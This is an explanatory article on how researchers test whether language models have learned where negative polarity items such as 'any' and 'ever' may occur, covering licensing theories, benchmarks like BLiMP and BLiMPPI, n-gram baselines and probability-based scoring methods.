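# Testing Whether Language Models Have Learned Where Negative Polarity Items May Occur

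## What negative polarity items are and what a model must learn about them

A negative polarity item (NPI) is a word or phrase, such as "any" or "ever", that is acceptable only in certain contexts, typically under negation. For example, "Bill didn't buy any books" is acceptable, but "\*Bill bought any books" is not, which linguists mark with an asterisk. Penka's *Negative and Positive Polarity Items* also lists the verb "bother", the particle "yet" and idioms for tiny amounts, such as "lift a finger", as English NPIs. *Do Language Models Understand Anything?* (Jumelet and Hupkes, 2018) cites reports of NPIs in at least 40 languages.

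"Bill bought any books" is unacceptable, even though what it would mean makes sense. Barker (2017), in *Negative Polarity as Scope Marking*, points out that an NPI like "anyone" seems to contribute only "there is some person", which would make perfect sense in a positive sentence too. A learner therefore can't rely on plausibility and has to learn a restriction on the word itself, which involves both the sentence's structure and its meaning.

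For that reason NPIs make a good test of neural language models, programs that learn to predict words from large amounts of text. They are also a hard test. DeCarlo, Palmer and colleagues (2023), in *NPIs Aren't Exactly Easy*, compare them with subject-verb agreement, which small models learned quite well from modest amounts of text. Every finite clause has a subject and a verb that agrees with it, so text contains plenty of evidence about agreement. By contrast, many contexts that allow an NPI don't contain one, and those contexts are varied.

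### Licensors and their scope

An NPI's licensor is the expression that makes it acceptable. In the sentence about Bill, the licensor is "n't". A licensing environment is a type of context in which NPIs are acceptable, and negation is only one of these. Penka's list for "ever" also includes half-negative words such as "few", "rarely" and "hardly", the word "without", the complement of "doubt", comparatives, if-clauses, questions, and the part of a sentence that restricts "every" ("everyone who has ever been to Paris"). A question may contain no licensing word. In "Have you ever been there?", the word order licenses "ever".

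An NPI must be inside its licensor's scope, the part of the sentence over which the licensor takes effect. "\*The man who didn't call bought any books" is unacceptable even though "n't" comes before "any", because "any" is outside the scope of the negation. Linguists usually approximate scope with c-command, a relation between positions in the tree that represents a sentence's structure. *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing* (Jumelet, Denić and colleagues, 2021) defines a licensor as c-commanding an NPI if the NPI is the licensor's sister (the other branch from the same node) or is anywhere inside that sister.

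```
S
├─ Bill
└─ VP
   ├─ did
   └─ VP
      ├─ not
      └─ VP   (sister of "not")
         ├─ buy
         └─ NP
            ├─ any
            └─ books
```

Here "not" c-commands "buy", "any" and "books". It does not c-command the subject, so "\*Anyone didn't come" is bad, even though a listener could easily guess the intended meaning, "nobody came". In the sentence about the man who didn't call, the negation c-commands only "call".

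The number of words between a negative polarity item and its licensor does not matter. *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "No woman who struggles with the condition of lactose intolerance ever drinks milk", with nine words between "no" and "ever". Strictly, the whole phrase from "no" to "intolerance" c-commands "ever", because the phrase's sister is the verb phrase containing "ever".

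C-command only approximates where NPIs may occur, since it rules out some acceptable sentences and allows some unacceptable ones. Penka cites the acceptable sentence "A doctor who knew anything about acupuncture was not available", in which "anything" comes before "not" and is not c-commanded by it. The sentence seems to be acceptable because a listener can understand the whole subject as falling under the negation. Conversely, "\*Bill didn't give everyone anything" is unacceptable even though the negation c-commands "anything". Gajewski (2011), in *Licensing strong NPIs*, treats this as a standard case of intervention, in which "everyone" comes between the licensor and the NPI and blocks the licensing. Gajewski reports the linguist Chierchia's explanation that the sentence suggests Bill did give someone something, and that this positive suggestion spoils the negative context.

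### Downward entailment

The most influential proposal about what the licensing environments share, made by the linguists Fauconnier and Ladusaw in the 1970s, is that NPIs occur in downward-entailing contexts. A context is downward-entailing if a true sentence stays true when a more specific term replaces a general one in that context. Formally, a context f is downward-entailing if it reverses the direction of entailment, so that whenever x entails y, f(y) entails f(x).

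For example, let B be the set of people who bought a book and N the set of people who bought a novel. Every novel is a book, so N is a subset of B. "Bill didn't buy a book" means that Bill is not in B. He is therefore not in N either, so "Bill didn't buy a novel" follows, and the context is downward-entailing. "Some student bought a book" means that at least one student is in B, but that student may have bought only a cookbook and not be in N, so "Some student bought a novel" does not follow. The valid inference runs from "novel" to "book", which makes the context upward-entailing. As expected, "any" is unacceptable in this context, as in "\*Some student bought any books".

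"Every" provides better evidence, because it creates both kinds of context. Penka observes that if everyone who owns a dog has to pay a fee, then everyone who owns a terrier has to pay it. But if everyone who wants to join a club has to own a dog, it doesn't follow that they have to own a terrier. NPIs can occur in the first context, as in "Everyone who answered any question correctly passed the test", but not in the second, as in "\*Everyone who passed the test answered any question correctly". A learner that knew only that "every" and "any" often occur together would wrongly accept the second sentence.

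There are well-known exceptions. "Only Bill ate anything" is good English, yet "Only Bill ate a vegetable" does not entail "Only Bill ate kale", since Bill may have eaten carrots. To handle such cases, the linguist von Fintel proposed Strawson entailment, which tests an inference only after granting what the conclusion presupposes (takes for granted). "Only Bill ate kale" presupposes that Bill ate kale, and once we grant that, the inference from "Only Bill ate a vegetable" is valid.

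Strawson entailment does not explain every case. Barker gives the example of "most". "Most students left" does not entail "Most tall students left", whether or not presuppositions are assumed to hold, but "Most students with any amount of money left" is acceptable. Downward entailment isn't sufficient either. "Zero or more students read a book" is true whatever the students did, so replacing "book" with "novel" can never make it false, and the context is trivially downward-entailing. Yet "\*Zero or more students read anything" is unacceptable.

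### Nonveridicality

The main rival account, from the linguist Giannakidou, ties NPIs to nonveridical contexts. A context is nonveridical if it does not entail that the clause inside it is true. "Ann doubts that Bill ate some fish" leaves open whether Bill ate fish, so "doubt" is nonveridical, and "Ann doubts that Bill ate any fish" is acceptable. The account easily explains why NPIs can occur in questions and if-clauses, since neither commits the speaker to the truth of the clause inside.

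"Only" is an even worse problem for the nonveridicality account. "Only Ann saw anything" entails that Ann saw something, so the context is veridical and should not license "anything". Barker adds "exactly two" and "most" to the counterexamples. Conversely, some nonveridical contexts do not license "any". Tang (2026), in *Mandarin Wh-Indefinites Follow Nonveridicality in Multilingual LLMs, Unlike English any*, gives the example of "perhaps": "\*Perhaps Tom bought anything" is bad, although Mandarin has indefinites that are natural in that position.

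| Context | Downward-entailing? | Nonveridical? | "Any" acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not", "doubt" | yes | yes | yes |
| if-clause | with Strawson entailment | yes | yes |
| "only Ann ..." | with Strawson entailment | no | yes |
| restriction of "most" | no | no | yes |
| "exactly two robots ..." | no | no | yes |
| "perhaps" | no | yes | no |
| "some student ..." | no | no | no |

Neither column matches the last one. Jumelet and Hupkes conclude that no overarching theory of NPIs exists yet, while Jumelet and colleagues call downward entailment in the licensor's scope a good approximation, which seems fair. Tests of a language model therefore have to be scored against what speakers accept, which is itself a matter of degree, and the theories can help decide which sentences to test. For example, a model that treated "any" as possible under "most" would violate Ladusaw's condition but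 be correct about English.

### Weak and strong items, and two complications

The examples so far have used "any" and "ever", which can occur in an unusually wide range of contexts for NPIs. "In weeks" is more restricted. Gajewski contrasts "No doctor has seen Mary in weeks" with the unacceptable "\*At most 5 doctors have seen Mary in weeks", although "At most 5 doctors have seen anyone" is acceptable. Linguists call the less restricted NPIs weak and the more restricted ones strong.

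On Zwarts's classic account of the difference, strong NPIs need an anti-additive licensor. A context f is anti-additive if f(A or B) is equivalent to f(A) and f(B). "No student smokes or drinks" is equivalent to "No student smokes and no student drinks", so "no student" is anti-additive. "At most three students" is not, because if exactly two students smoke and exactly two others drink, then at most three smoke and at most three drink, but four smoke or drink. The "or" sentence still entails the "and" sentence, but that half of the equivalence is just downward entailment.

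Gajewski proposes a simpler account. Both kinds of NPI need a downward-entailing context, but for weak NPIs only the asserted content counts, whereas for strong ones the presuppositions and implicatures (what a sentence suggests without asserting) must be downward-entailing as well. The argument relies on the word "only", which is anti-additive once presuppositions are set aside and so should license strong NPIs, but does not. On Gajewski's view, its positive presupposition prevents it from doing so.

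A scale from weak to strong does not fully capture where NPIs may occur. DeCarlo and colleagues adapt a table by the linguist Hoeksema that crosses eight English NPIs with nine environments. "Any" and "ever" are acceptable in all nine, and "exactly" (as in "None of the students have exactly been getting good grades") only under negation. But "yet" is acceptable with superlatives and not in wh-questions, while the "any" of "any better" is the reverse. Neither list of environments contains the other, so a model has to learn something closer to a separate list for each NPI than a position on a scale.

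"Any" also complicates the evidence because it has a second use, which linguists call free-choice "any", in sentences such as "Press any key to start". There it means something close to "every" and needs no negation. Training text contains both uses without marking which is which, and DeCarlo and colleagues suspect that all English NPIs are ambiguous in a similar way. For example, "John isn't remotely working" can mean that John is nowhere near working, or that John is in the office.

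English also has positive polarity items, such as "some", which resist negation. "I didn't call somebody" is grammatical, but it can only mean that there is a person I didn't call, not that I called nobody. "Some" and "any" arguably have the same meaning, as do "already" and "yet", so a model has to learn opposite restrictions for near-synonyms. The restriction on "some" is also harder to detect than the one on "any", because using "some" in a negated sentence rules out one reading but leaves the sentence acceptable.

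### What a language model computes

A language model computes probabilities, not judgments of whether sentences are good or bad. Given the words "Bill didn't buy", a left-to-right model computes a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, and uses it to compute the probability that each word in its vocabulary comes next. Training adjusts the network to make the words that came next in the training text more probable. It doesn't supply labels for which words are NPIs or rules for what negation does.

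In the models that Jumelet and colleagues trained, the hidden state has 650 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,000 words. The last step is linear, in that each word's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, with separate weights for each word. A rescaling then turns the scores into probabilities. So for "any" to be more probable after "Bill didn't buy" than after "Bill did buy", the two hidden states must differ in a way that raises the weighted sum for "any" relative to the sums for other words.

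As DeCarlo and colleagues note, no particular probability separates acceptable from unacceptable uses. "Any" is one word among thousands, and after "Bill didn't buy" the model may well assign a higher probability to "the" or "a", so the probability of "any" is informative only when compared across contexts.

Architectures differ in what context a model can use when predicting a word. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent network that reads a sentence word by word and carries a memory forward. In the sentence about lactose intolerance, any information the LSTM keeps about "no" must last through nine more updates to a fixed-size memory before "ever" appears. A transformer, the basis of current language models, uses attention, which lets the computation at one word draw directly on other words. In principle, this makes "no" as easy to reach from nine words away as from two.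 In left-to-right transformers such as GPT-2, attention covers only the preceding words, so the available context is the same as an LSTM's.

Masked models such as BERT are also transformers, but they predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. This matters when the licensor comes after the NPI, as in "The doctor who knew anything about acupuncture was not available". A left-to-right model has met no licensor when it reaches "anything", so a low probability there is weak evidence that it hasn't learned where NPIs may occur. A masked model can also use "was not available". DeCarlo and colleagues tested both kinds of model and tried to write sentences in which the words after the NPI gave no clue about it, so that the left-to-right models would not be at a disadvantage.

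### Three things to know, and how counting can imitate them

To master NPIs fully, a model must learn which words are NPIs, which environments license each one, and where a licensor's scope begins and ends. It could learn much about the first two from which words occur together, without learning anything about entailment or structure.

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and Ducott (2009), in *Without a 'doubt'?*, showed that counting the words near NPIs can identify downward-entailing operators. They took about twenty English NPIs and 1.8 million sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, and collected the words to the left of each NPI, back to the nearest comma or semicolon. They excluded any stretch that contained one of ten familiar operators, such as "not" or "without", and looked for words that were more frequent in the remaining stretches than in the corpus as a whole. They then lowered the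 scores of words that ranked highly only because they occurred alongside better candidates. The program used no parser and no information about meaning. Its top 60 words were all downward-entailing, in a broad sense that includes superlatives, comparatives and conditionals.

Counting the words that appear near NPIs also wrongly picks out some that are there by accident. "Vowed" made the top 150 because newspapers write "vowed to veto", and "one-day" because they write "biggest one-day drop".

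The licensor and the NPI are often close together, which helps a model that only counts word strings. Jumelet and Hupkes extracted sentences from Google Books in which a negative word licenses "any" or one of its relatives, and in 47.2% of them the two are two positions apart, as in "not buy any". But counts of short strings are not enough for high accuracy. Güven and colleagues tested a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it using such counts, on English minimal pairs (two sentences that differ in one respect, one acceptable and the other not). It preferred the acceptable sentence in 62.3% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Twelve multilingual neural models averaged 98.5%.

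That gap shows that four-word memory can't explain the neural models' success, but they could still be using a cruder rule over longer stretches, such as raising the probability of "any" whenever a negative word has occurred earlier in the sentence. Such a rule would be right most of the time in ordinary text. It would fail on "\*The man who didn't call bought any books", where "didn't" comes before "any" but is in the wrong structural position to permit it.

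## Building the test sentences

To detect a model that relies on such a rule, researchers need sentences on which the rule gives the wrong answer. They also need unacceptable sentences, which people rarely write, so they have to make their own. Some researchers take real sentences and remove the licensor, while others write templates and let a program fill in the words. Real sentences are varied and mostly sensible, but removing the licensor changes more than whether the NPI is acceptable. Templates give researchers control over every word, but the sentences are repetitive and sometimes very odd.

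### Rewriting sentences from books

Jumelet and Hupkes started from 11.2 million automatically parsed sentences from Google Books. About 302,000 of them contained "any" or one of six related words, such as "anything" and "anymore". They kept a sentence only if "not", "n't", "never" or "nobody" licensed the NPI, and if the negative word and the NPI matched one of six parse-tree patterns. That left 112,299 sentences.

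| What the licensor takes scope over | Example, with the scope in brackets | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| verb phrase, after an auxiliary | He didn't [have any trouble going along] | 70,017 |
| verb phrase, after a modal verb | I could not [let anything happen to either of them] | 27,698 |
| noun, prepositional or adjective phrase | There wasn't [any doubt in his mind] | 8,708 |
| verb phrase, directly after the subject | Those words never [lead to anything good] | 3,564 |
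| clause | The trick is not [to process any of the information I encounter] | 1,347 |
| phrase followed by an adverb | There was not [a trace of water anywhere] | 930 |

The patterns show where the licensor's scope ends, which a plain search for "not" followed by "any" would miss. Requiring a negation in the right place also excludes most free-choice uses of "any". But the patterns make the corpus narrow. It has no NPIs licensed by questions or conditionals, and the auxiliary and modal patterns make up 87% of it. A model could do well on these sentences without having learned much about any licensor except "not".

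To make unacceptable versions, Jumelet and Hupkes deleted "not" and "never" and changed "nobody" to "everybody", so that "Bill did not buy any books" became "\*Bill did buy any books". To check the effect of the rewriting itself, they left the NPI out of the calculation, and the LSTM they tested still gave the original's words a higher average probability in 92.7% of cases. A likely reason is that "did buy" is emphatic and therefore unusual in writing, whatever comes after it. A model that had learned nothing about "any" would therefore still give the acceptable sentence a higher probability in most pairs and get a very high score.

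To fix this, they added two more sentences to each set, "Bill did not buy some books" and "Bill did buy some books". The two versions without "not" are identical up to "any" or "some", so the deletion affects both equally. If a model prefers "any" after "did not buy" and "some" after "did buy", neither the deletion nor a general preference for one of the two words can explain it.

Another risk with real sentences is that they were in the model's training data. A model that has memorised a sentence will assign it a higher probability than any altered version. This risk was lower for Jumelet and Hupkes because their model was trained on Wikipedia and their sentences came from books. Current models are trained on far more text, so researchers have to check for overlap. *RuBLiMP* (2024), a Russian benchmark made by altering real sentences, leaves out every pair whose original appears in the training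 data of any of 25 widely used models.

### Filling in templates

Warstadt, Cao and colleagues (2019) generated 136,000 English sentences from templates for *Investigating BERT's Knowledge of Language*. Each template gives the order of the parts of speech and details such as tense, and a program fills each slot from a vocabulary of more than 1,000 items. The vocabulary records features of each word, such as the kinds of noun a verb can combine with, so that the program avoids blatant nonsense. The sentences cover two NPIs, "any" and "ever", and nine environments: adverbs such as "rarely", conditionals, "no", "not", "only", quantifiers such as "every", embedded questions, simple questions and superlatives.

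In eight of the nine environments, the sentences come in sets of eight that cross three yes-or-no features (a 2×2×2 paradigm). The licensor is either present or replaced by a similar word that doesn't license NPIs. The NPI is either present or replaced by an ordinary word. Finally, the NPI or its replacement is either inside or outside the scope of the licensor or its replacement. Here is a complete set for embedded questions, where the licensor is "whether":

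| Licensor | NPI | In scope | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | Those boys wonder whether the doctors ever went to an art gallery. |
| yes | yes | no | \*Those boys ever wonder whether the doctors went to an art gallery. |
| yes | no | yes | Those boys wonder whether the doctors often went to an art gallery. |
| yes | no | no | Those boys often wonder whether the doctors went to an art gallery. |
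| no | yes | yes | \*Those boys say that the doctors ever went to an art gallery. |
| no | yes | no | \*Those boys ever say that the doctors went to an art gallery. |
| no | no | yes | Those boys say that the doctors often went to an art gallery. |
| no | no | no | Those boys often say that the doctors went to an art gallery. |

The set yields five minimal pairs, each of which differs in one of the three features:

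- **Licensor:** "wonder whether the doctors ever went" and "\*say that the doctors ever went"
- **Scope:** "wonder whether the doctors ever went" and "\*ever wonder whether the doctors went"
- **NPI, with a licensor but outside its scope:** "often wonder whether the doctors went" and "\*ever wonder whether the doctors went"
- **NPI, in the lower clause without a licensor:** "say that the doctors often went" and "\*say that the doctors ever went"
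- **NPI, in the upper clause without a licensor:** "often say that the doctors went" and "\*ever say that the doctors went"

Simple questions such as "Has the guy worked with any teenagers?" yield only four sentences and two pairs, because the question's scope covers the whole sentence.

A model that gave "ever" a lower probability than "often" everywhere would pass all three NPI pairs without having learned anything about licensing. The licensor and scope pairs prevent this by keeping "ever" in both sentences. However, the licensor pair also changes the verb, from "wonder" to "say". A model could also pass the scope pair by learning only that an NPI must come after its licensor, because the unacceptable sentence has "ever" before "whether". Warstadt, Cao and colleagues also used 104 handwritten sentences from another study, some of which have the NPI after the licensor but outside its scope.

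To check the labels, Warstadt, Cao and colleagues had native English speakers rate about 500 of the sentences from 1 to 6, with 20 people per sentence. If ratings of 4 and above count as acceptable, people agreed with the intended label 82.8% of the time. Agreement was 87.3% for "ever" but only 78.3% for "any", because people too often accepted "any" in sentences that were meant to be unacceptable. The researchers suspect that free-choice readings of "any" come to mind more easily than linguists usually report.

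Agreement with the labels also varied widely between environments. For embedded questions, most raters accepted 97.5% of the sentences labeled acceptable and only 8.3% of those labeled unacceptable. But they accepted 37.5% of the conditionals labeled unacceptable. For quantifiers, they accepted just 55% of the sentences labeled acceptable, such as "Every actress who was talking about any high schools criticizes the children". When a model's judgments differ from the labels for conditionals or quantifiers, they may still match those of English speakers.

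### BLiMP's seven sets

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) applied the template method to English grammar in general, with 1,000 minimal pairs for each of 67 contrasts. Seven of the 67 sets are about NPIs, and all seven use "ever". The two sentences in a pair have the same length and differ in at most one vocabulary item, though the word order may change. The table gives an example from each set, with the accuracy of a 5-gram model and of individual people.

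| Acceptable | Unacceptable | 5-gram | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should Monica ever grin? | \*Monica should ever grin. | 1% | 98% |
| Even these trucks have often slowed. | \*Even these trucks have ever slowed. | 47% | 83% |
| Many skateboards also roll. | \*Many skateboards ever roll. | 47% | 98% |
| Only Bill would ever complain. | \*Even Bill would ever complain. | 57% | 92% |
| Only those doctors who Karla respects ever conceal many snakes. | With "only" moved: \*Those doctors who only Karla respects ever conceal many snakes. | 30% | 72% |
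| Those banks had not ever lied. | \*Those banks had really ever lied. | 93% | 93% |
| Those turtles that are boring April could not ever break those couches. | With "not" moved: \*Those turtles that are not boring April could ever break those couches. | 45% | 81% |

The sentences about doctors and turtles test scope better than the embedded-question pair does. The licensor comes before "ever" in both versions, so a model can't tell them apart just by checking for an earlier licensor. A preference for nearby licensors would favor the acceptable turtle sentence, where "not" is right next to "ever", but it would also favor the unacceptable doctor sentence, where "only" is closer to "ever" than in the acceptable one.

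Each set also had to match human judgments. Twenty people chose the better sentence in each of five pairs per set, and a set passed if the majority made the intended choice in at least four pairs. The 67 sets exclude two that failed.

Templates produce sentences that nobody would write, as in the snake example. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues argue that this is harmless because both sentences in a pair are equally implausible. In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) reply that implausibility may interact with the grammatical contrast. They cite evidence that it can affect people's judgements even when they only have to choose between two sentences. They also object that all the sentences from one template have essentially the same structure, which seems the more serious problem. A thousand pairs from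 one template average out the effects of particular words but still test only one construction.

### Editing treebank sentences

Güven and colleagues returned to real sentences for BLiMPPI, a set of 12,866 minimal pairs in 33 languages. Most of the sentences come from Universal Dependencies, a collection of treebanks (texts with annotated grammatical structure) that uses one annotation scheme for many languages. For English and Dutch, they also used linguists' databases of NPIs and their licensors.

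For the treebank sentences, a program finds the licensor by climbing the tree from the NPI to the main word of its clause and looking for a licensor attached there. In "I don't think he ever lied", it climbs from "ever" to "lied", finds no licensor, continues to "think" and finds "n't". It can continue because the lower clause is the complement of "think", and the scope of negation extends into complements. It does not climb out of relative or adverbial clauses, because a licensor outside them normally can't license an NPI inside. The program discards sentences in which two licensors have overlapping scopes, since the NPI might still be acceptable after one was removed.

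The program then makes the unacceptable sentence with one of four kinds of edit:

| Edit | Original | Result |
|---|---|---|
| delete the licensor | It suddenly did not seem to matter anymore. | \*It suddenly did seem to matter anymore. |
| swap the licensor | I had hardly ever spoken to him before. | \*I had easily ever spoken to him before. |
| undo a question's word order | Have you sent this to congress yet? | \*You have sent this to congress yet. |
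| change the verb's ending | Ahmet hiçbir şey yapmadı. (Turkish: "Ahmet didn't do anything.") | \*Ahmet hiçbir şey yaptı. |

This method gives much more varied sentences than a template does, but it doesn't work for every environment. Güven and colleagues left out conditionals and comparatives because they could not turn these into suitable minimal pairs.

Native speakers or linguists helped develop the material for seven languages. For 17 others, speakers audited a sample of up to 30 pairs per language. In 61 of their 638 judgements (9.6%), the auditors flagged a pair as lacking the intended contrast. The rate was much higher for English, where the one auditor flagged 9 of 30 pairs. In Hindi, one auditor flagged 4 of 15.

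These rates don't estimate the share of bad pairs in the whole benchmark. A third of each sample was the pairs on which models most strongly preferred the wrong sentence, and faulty pairs are likely to be common among those. Another third was the pairs on which models most strongly preferred the right sentence, and only the rest was random. The audit also came before the final corrections. In English, some pairs with "anyone" were faulty because the edited sentence was acceptable on a free-choice reading, as in "She talks to anyone". Others were faulty because they replaced "without" with "with", turning "without saying anything" into "with saying anything". The preposition makes that phrase ungrammatical, so a model can reject it without having learned that "anything" is an NPI. Güven and colleagues removed "anyone" and restricted the swap to cases where a noun phrase follows "without".

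### Length, replacement words and free choice

A designer should first check the length of the test sentences, whatever their source. A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so each extra word lowers it. Deleting a licensor makes the unacceptable sentence shorter, so it may get a higher probability for that reason alone.

Güven and colleagues tested for this length effect in the seven languages for which they had both deletions and swaps. Their 12 multilingual models averaged 90.8% on deletions and 93.1% on swaps, while the 5-gram model scored 60.0% and 71.6%. They conclude that length does not distort the results for neural models. The difference for those models is small, but it is in the direction a length effect would produce. Another possible cause is that some swaps are too easy. For example, "I had easily spoken to him before" is strange even without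 "ever".

A replacement word should fit the sentence as well as the licensor did. Repeating the comparison without the NPI, as Jumelet and Hupkes did, shows whether it does. If the model still scores the original much higher, the pair is partly measuring something other than NPI licensing. Using several replacements also helps. Warstadt, Cao and colleagues replaced "every" with "some", "many" or "more than three", and "ever" with "often", "sometimes" or "certainly".

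How common the other words in the sentence are also matters. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) regenerates BLiMP's pairs with common, rare and very rare nouns, verbs and adjectives. Rare words lower scores most on contrasts that depend on knowledge of a particular word, and less on those with an overt grammatical marker. A high score on sentences made of common words may therefore not carry over to sentences with rarer ones.

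Free-choice readings are a problem mainly for "any" and its relatives. Using only "ever", as BLiMP does, largely avoids them but tests a single NPI. A designer who wants to keep "any" can avoid generic sentences, habitual sentences and modal verbs, which is where free-choice "any" occurs according to Jumelet and Hupkes. For example, "She talks to anyone" is acceptable because it describes a habit, but "\*She talked to anyone at noon yesterday" is unacceptable because it describes a single event. People should still judge the resulting sentences, because the ratings of "any" show how easily linguists underestimate the free-choice reading.

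### What a 5-gram model can already solve

If a 5-gram model can solve a pair from four words of context, a neural model may be solving it without any knowledge of scope. On BLiMP's NPI sets, the 5-gram model averaged 45.5%, against 88.1% for individual people, but its scores varied widely between sets. It scored 93% for "had not ever lied", presumably because "not ever" is a more common string than "really ever". It scored only 1% on questions, where guessing would get about half right, so it almost always preferred the statement. Designers should therefore look at the baseline for each set separately.

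The baseline should also learn from the same text as the model under test. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues did this with BabyBERTa, a small transformer trained on speech to children. They trained one 5-gram model on the words of the same text and another on its parts of speech. BabyBERTa's scores look much less impressive because at least one of the two beat it on 11 of the 23 sets in Zorro, a simpler relative of BLiMP.

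Güven and colleagues used the 5-gram model to divide their benchmark into pairs it solved and pairs it failed. Their 12 multilingual models averaged 94.5% on the solved pairs and 87.7% on the failed ones. This split predicted the models' errors better than any other factor they examined, including the distance between the licensor and the NPI. The table shows the split for Google's Gemma-3 models, with sizes in billions of parameters, and for Goldfish, a family of small models each trained on a single language.

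| Model | Pairs the 5-gram solved | Pairs the 5-gram failed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 92.5% | 79.4% | 13.1 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 96.1% | 86.6% | 9.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 97.9% | 94.2% | 3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 98.9% | 96.1% | 2.8 |
| Goldfish, 100 MB of text | 93.5% | 73.6% | 19.9 |
| Goldfish, 1 GB of text | 98.5% | 87.8% | 10.7 |

The gap shrinks as models get larger in every family that Güven and colleagues tested at more than one size, but size isn't the only influence. Llama-3.1 70B still has a gap of 6.9 points, more than twice that of the smaller Gemma-3 27B, and Goldfish's gap nearly halves with more training text.

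Part of the shrinkage is also a ceiling effect, because scores near 100% leave little room for a gap. The ratio between the error rates doesn't shrink. Gemma-3 1B gets 7.5% of the solved pairs and 20.6% of the failed pairs wrong, nearly three times the rate. For Gemma-3 27B the figures are 1.1% and 3.9%, about three and a half times the rate. The largest Gemma model makes far fewer mistakes, but they are at least as concentrated in the pairs where local word counts don't help.

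The 5-gram model can solve a pair even when nearby words don't show that the NPI is licensed. Guessing would solve half of the pairs, and the model averaged only 63.2% over the 33 languages. It can also succeed because the edit creates a less common string, for example if "did seem" is rarer than "did not seem". Its score depends heavily on the kind of edit. In Finnish and Lithuanian, where Güven and colleagues kept the negation and replaced the NPI with a word like "someone", the model scored about 89%.

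## Scoring a model by the probabilities it assigns

Researchers use several rules to decide which sentence in a test pair the model prefers. All of them start from the probability the model gives each word in its context, but they can produce opposite results for the same pair.

### Surprisal, perplexity and accuracy

The surprisal of a word w is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it in its context C:

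```
S(w | C) = −log P(w | C)
```

If the logarithm is to base 2, surprisal is measured in bits, so a word with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. A word with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0.

Because a sentence's probability is a product, its log-probability, LP, is a sum:

```
LP(s) = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + ... + log P(wₙ | w₁ ... wₙ₋₁)
```

Perplexity is the exponential of the mean surprisal per word, using natural logarithms:

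```
perplexity(s) = exp(−LP(s) / n)
```

A perplexity of 100 means that the model's predictions were as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 100 equally likely words. Strictly, n is the number of tokens, the units into which a model divides text, and a rare word may be several tokens.

*Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) correctly describes surprisal, log-probability and perplexity as transformations of the same quantity, but only perplexity divides by length, so it can rank sentences of different lengths differently. Suppose a six-token sentence has a log-probability of −30, and deleting its licensor gives a five-token sentence with a log-probability of −27. The shorter sentence is more probable, but its mean surprisal is 5.4, against 5.0 for the longer one, so the longer sentence has the lower (better) perplexity. If both sentences have the same number of tokens,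 log-probability and perplexity always favor the same one.

Minimal-pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the acceptable sentence g gets a better score than the unacceptable sentence b:

```
accuracy = (number of pairs with LP(g) > LP(b)) / (number of pairs)
```

Accuracy treats a narrow win and a huge one alike, so *FreqBLiMP* also reports the margin, LP(g) − LP(b).

### Whole sentences, single words and masked positions

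The simplest method is to compare the log probabilities the model assigns to the two complete sentences in a pair. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, chose this method over comparing single words because it is more general, and BLiMP uses it too. It works for any pair, but the score includes every word, including words unrelated to the NPI.

Another method compares the probability of the NPI after two different contexts. For example, *Language Modelling as a Multi-Task Problem* (2021) compares the probability of "ever" after "A lady rarely" with its probability after "A lady sometimes". Warstadt and colleagues call this the two-prefix method. In their one-prefix method, the context stays the same and the word changes, as with "also" and "ever" after "Many skateboards". Both methods ignore the words after the critical one, so they need pairs in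 which that word, and nothing before it, shows which sentence is unacceptable.

To test masked models such as BERT, DeCarlo and colleagues replaced the NPI with a mask and measured the log-probability of the NPI at that position. For left-to-right models, they cut the sentence off just before the NPI and measured its log-probability as the continuation. For both, they subtracted the log-probability of the same NPI in a context that doesn't license it, such as "\*Laws have done any harm". A positive difference means the NPI is more probable in the licensing context. The method works only for NPIs that are a single token, so they left out "at all" and "in years" for all models, and "squat" and "remotely" for the LLaMA models.

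With a masked model, the researcher can also reverse the test by masking the licensor and comparing the probabilities of "rarely" and "sometimes" when "ever" follows. The model can also score a whole sentence if the researcher masks each token in turn and adds up the log-probabilities. However, if a word consists of several tokens, the visible ones may make the masked one easy to predict. *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (2025) therefore masks each token together with any later tokens in the same word.

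Warstadt and colleagues compared the whole-sentence and prefix methods on the parts of BLiMP where more than one of these methods can be used. Average accuracies were similar, and they saw no strong argument against using whole sentences alone. But Transformer-XL, an early transformer, did much worse on agreement when they scored whole sentences, apparently because irrelevant words at the end often reversed a correct preference. GPT-2, however, did better on reflexives such as "himself" with whole-sentence scoring.

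### When the licensor is a rare word

NPI pairs are especially likely to cause such disagreements because the two sentences often differ in the licensor, and some licensors are rare. The table shows four sentences with invented natural-log probabilities. "Scarcely" licenses "any", while "already" does not.

| Sentence | Bill had | adverb | eaten | any / the | bread | LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
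| Bill had scarcely eaten any bread. | −9.0 | −11.0 | −5.0 | −2.5 | −6.0 | −33.5 |
| \*Bill had already eaten any bread. | −9.0 | −4.0 | −4.5 | −6.5 | −6.0 | −30.0 |
| Bill had scarcely eaten the bread. | −9.0 | −11.0 | −5.0 | −3.0 | −5.0 | −33.0 |
| Bill had already eaten the bread. | −9.0 | −4.0 | −4.5 | −1.5 | −5.0 | −24.0 |

The whole-sentence scores are −33.5 with "scarcely" and −30.0 with "already", so the model fails this pair. At the NPI, the scores are −2.5 and −6.5, so "any" is about 55 times as probable after "scarcely eaten" as after "already eaten", and the model passes. The whole-sentence method gives the wrong result because the log probability of "scarcely" is 7 lower than that of "already", which outweighs the difference of 4 in the other direction at "any". Dividing by length doesn't help, since both sentences have six words.

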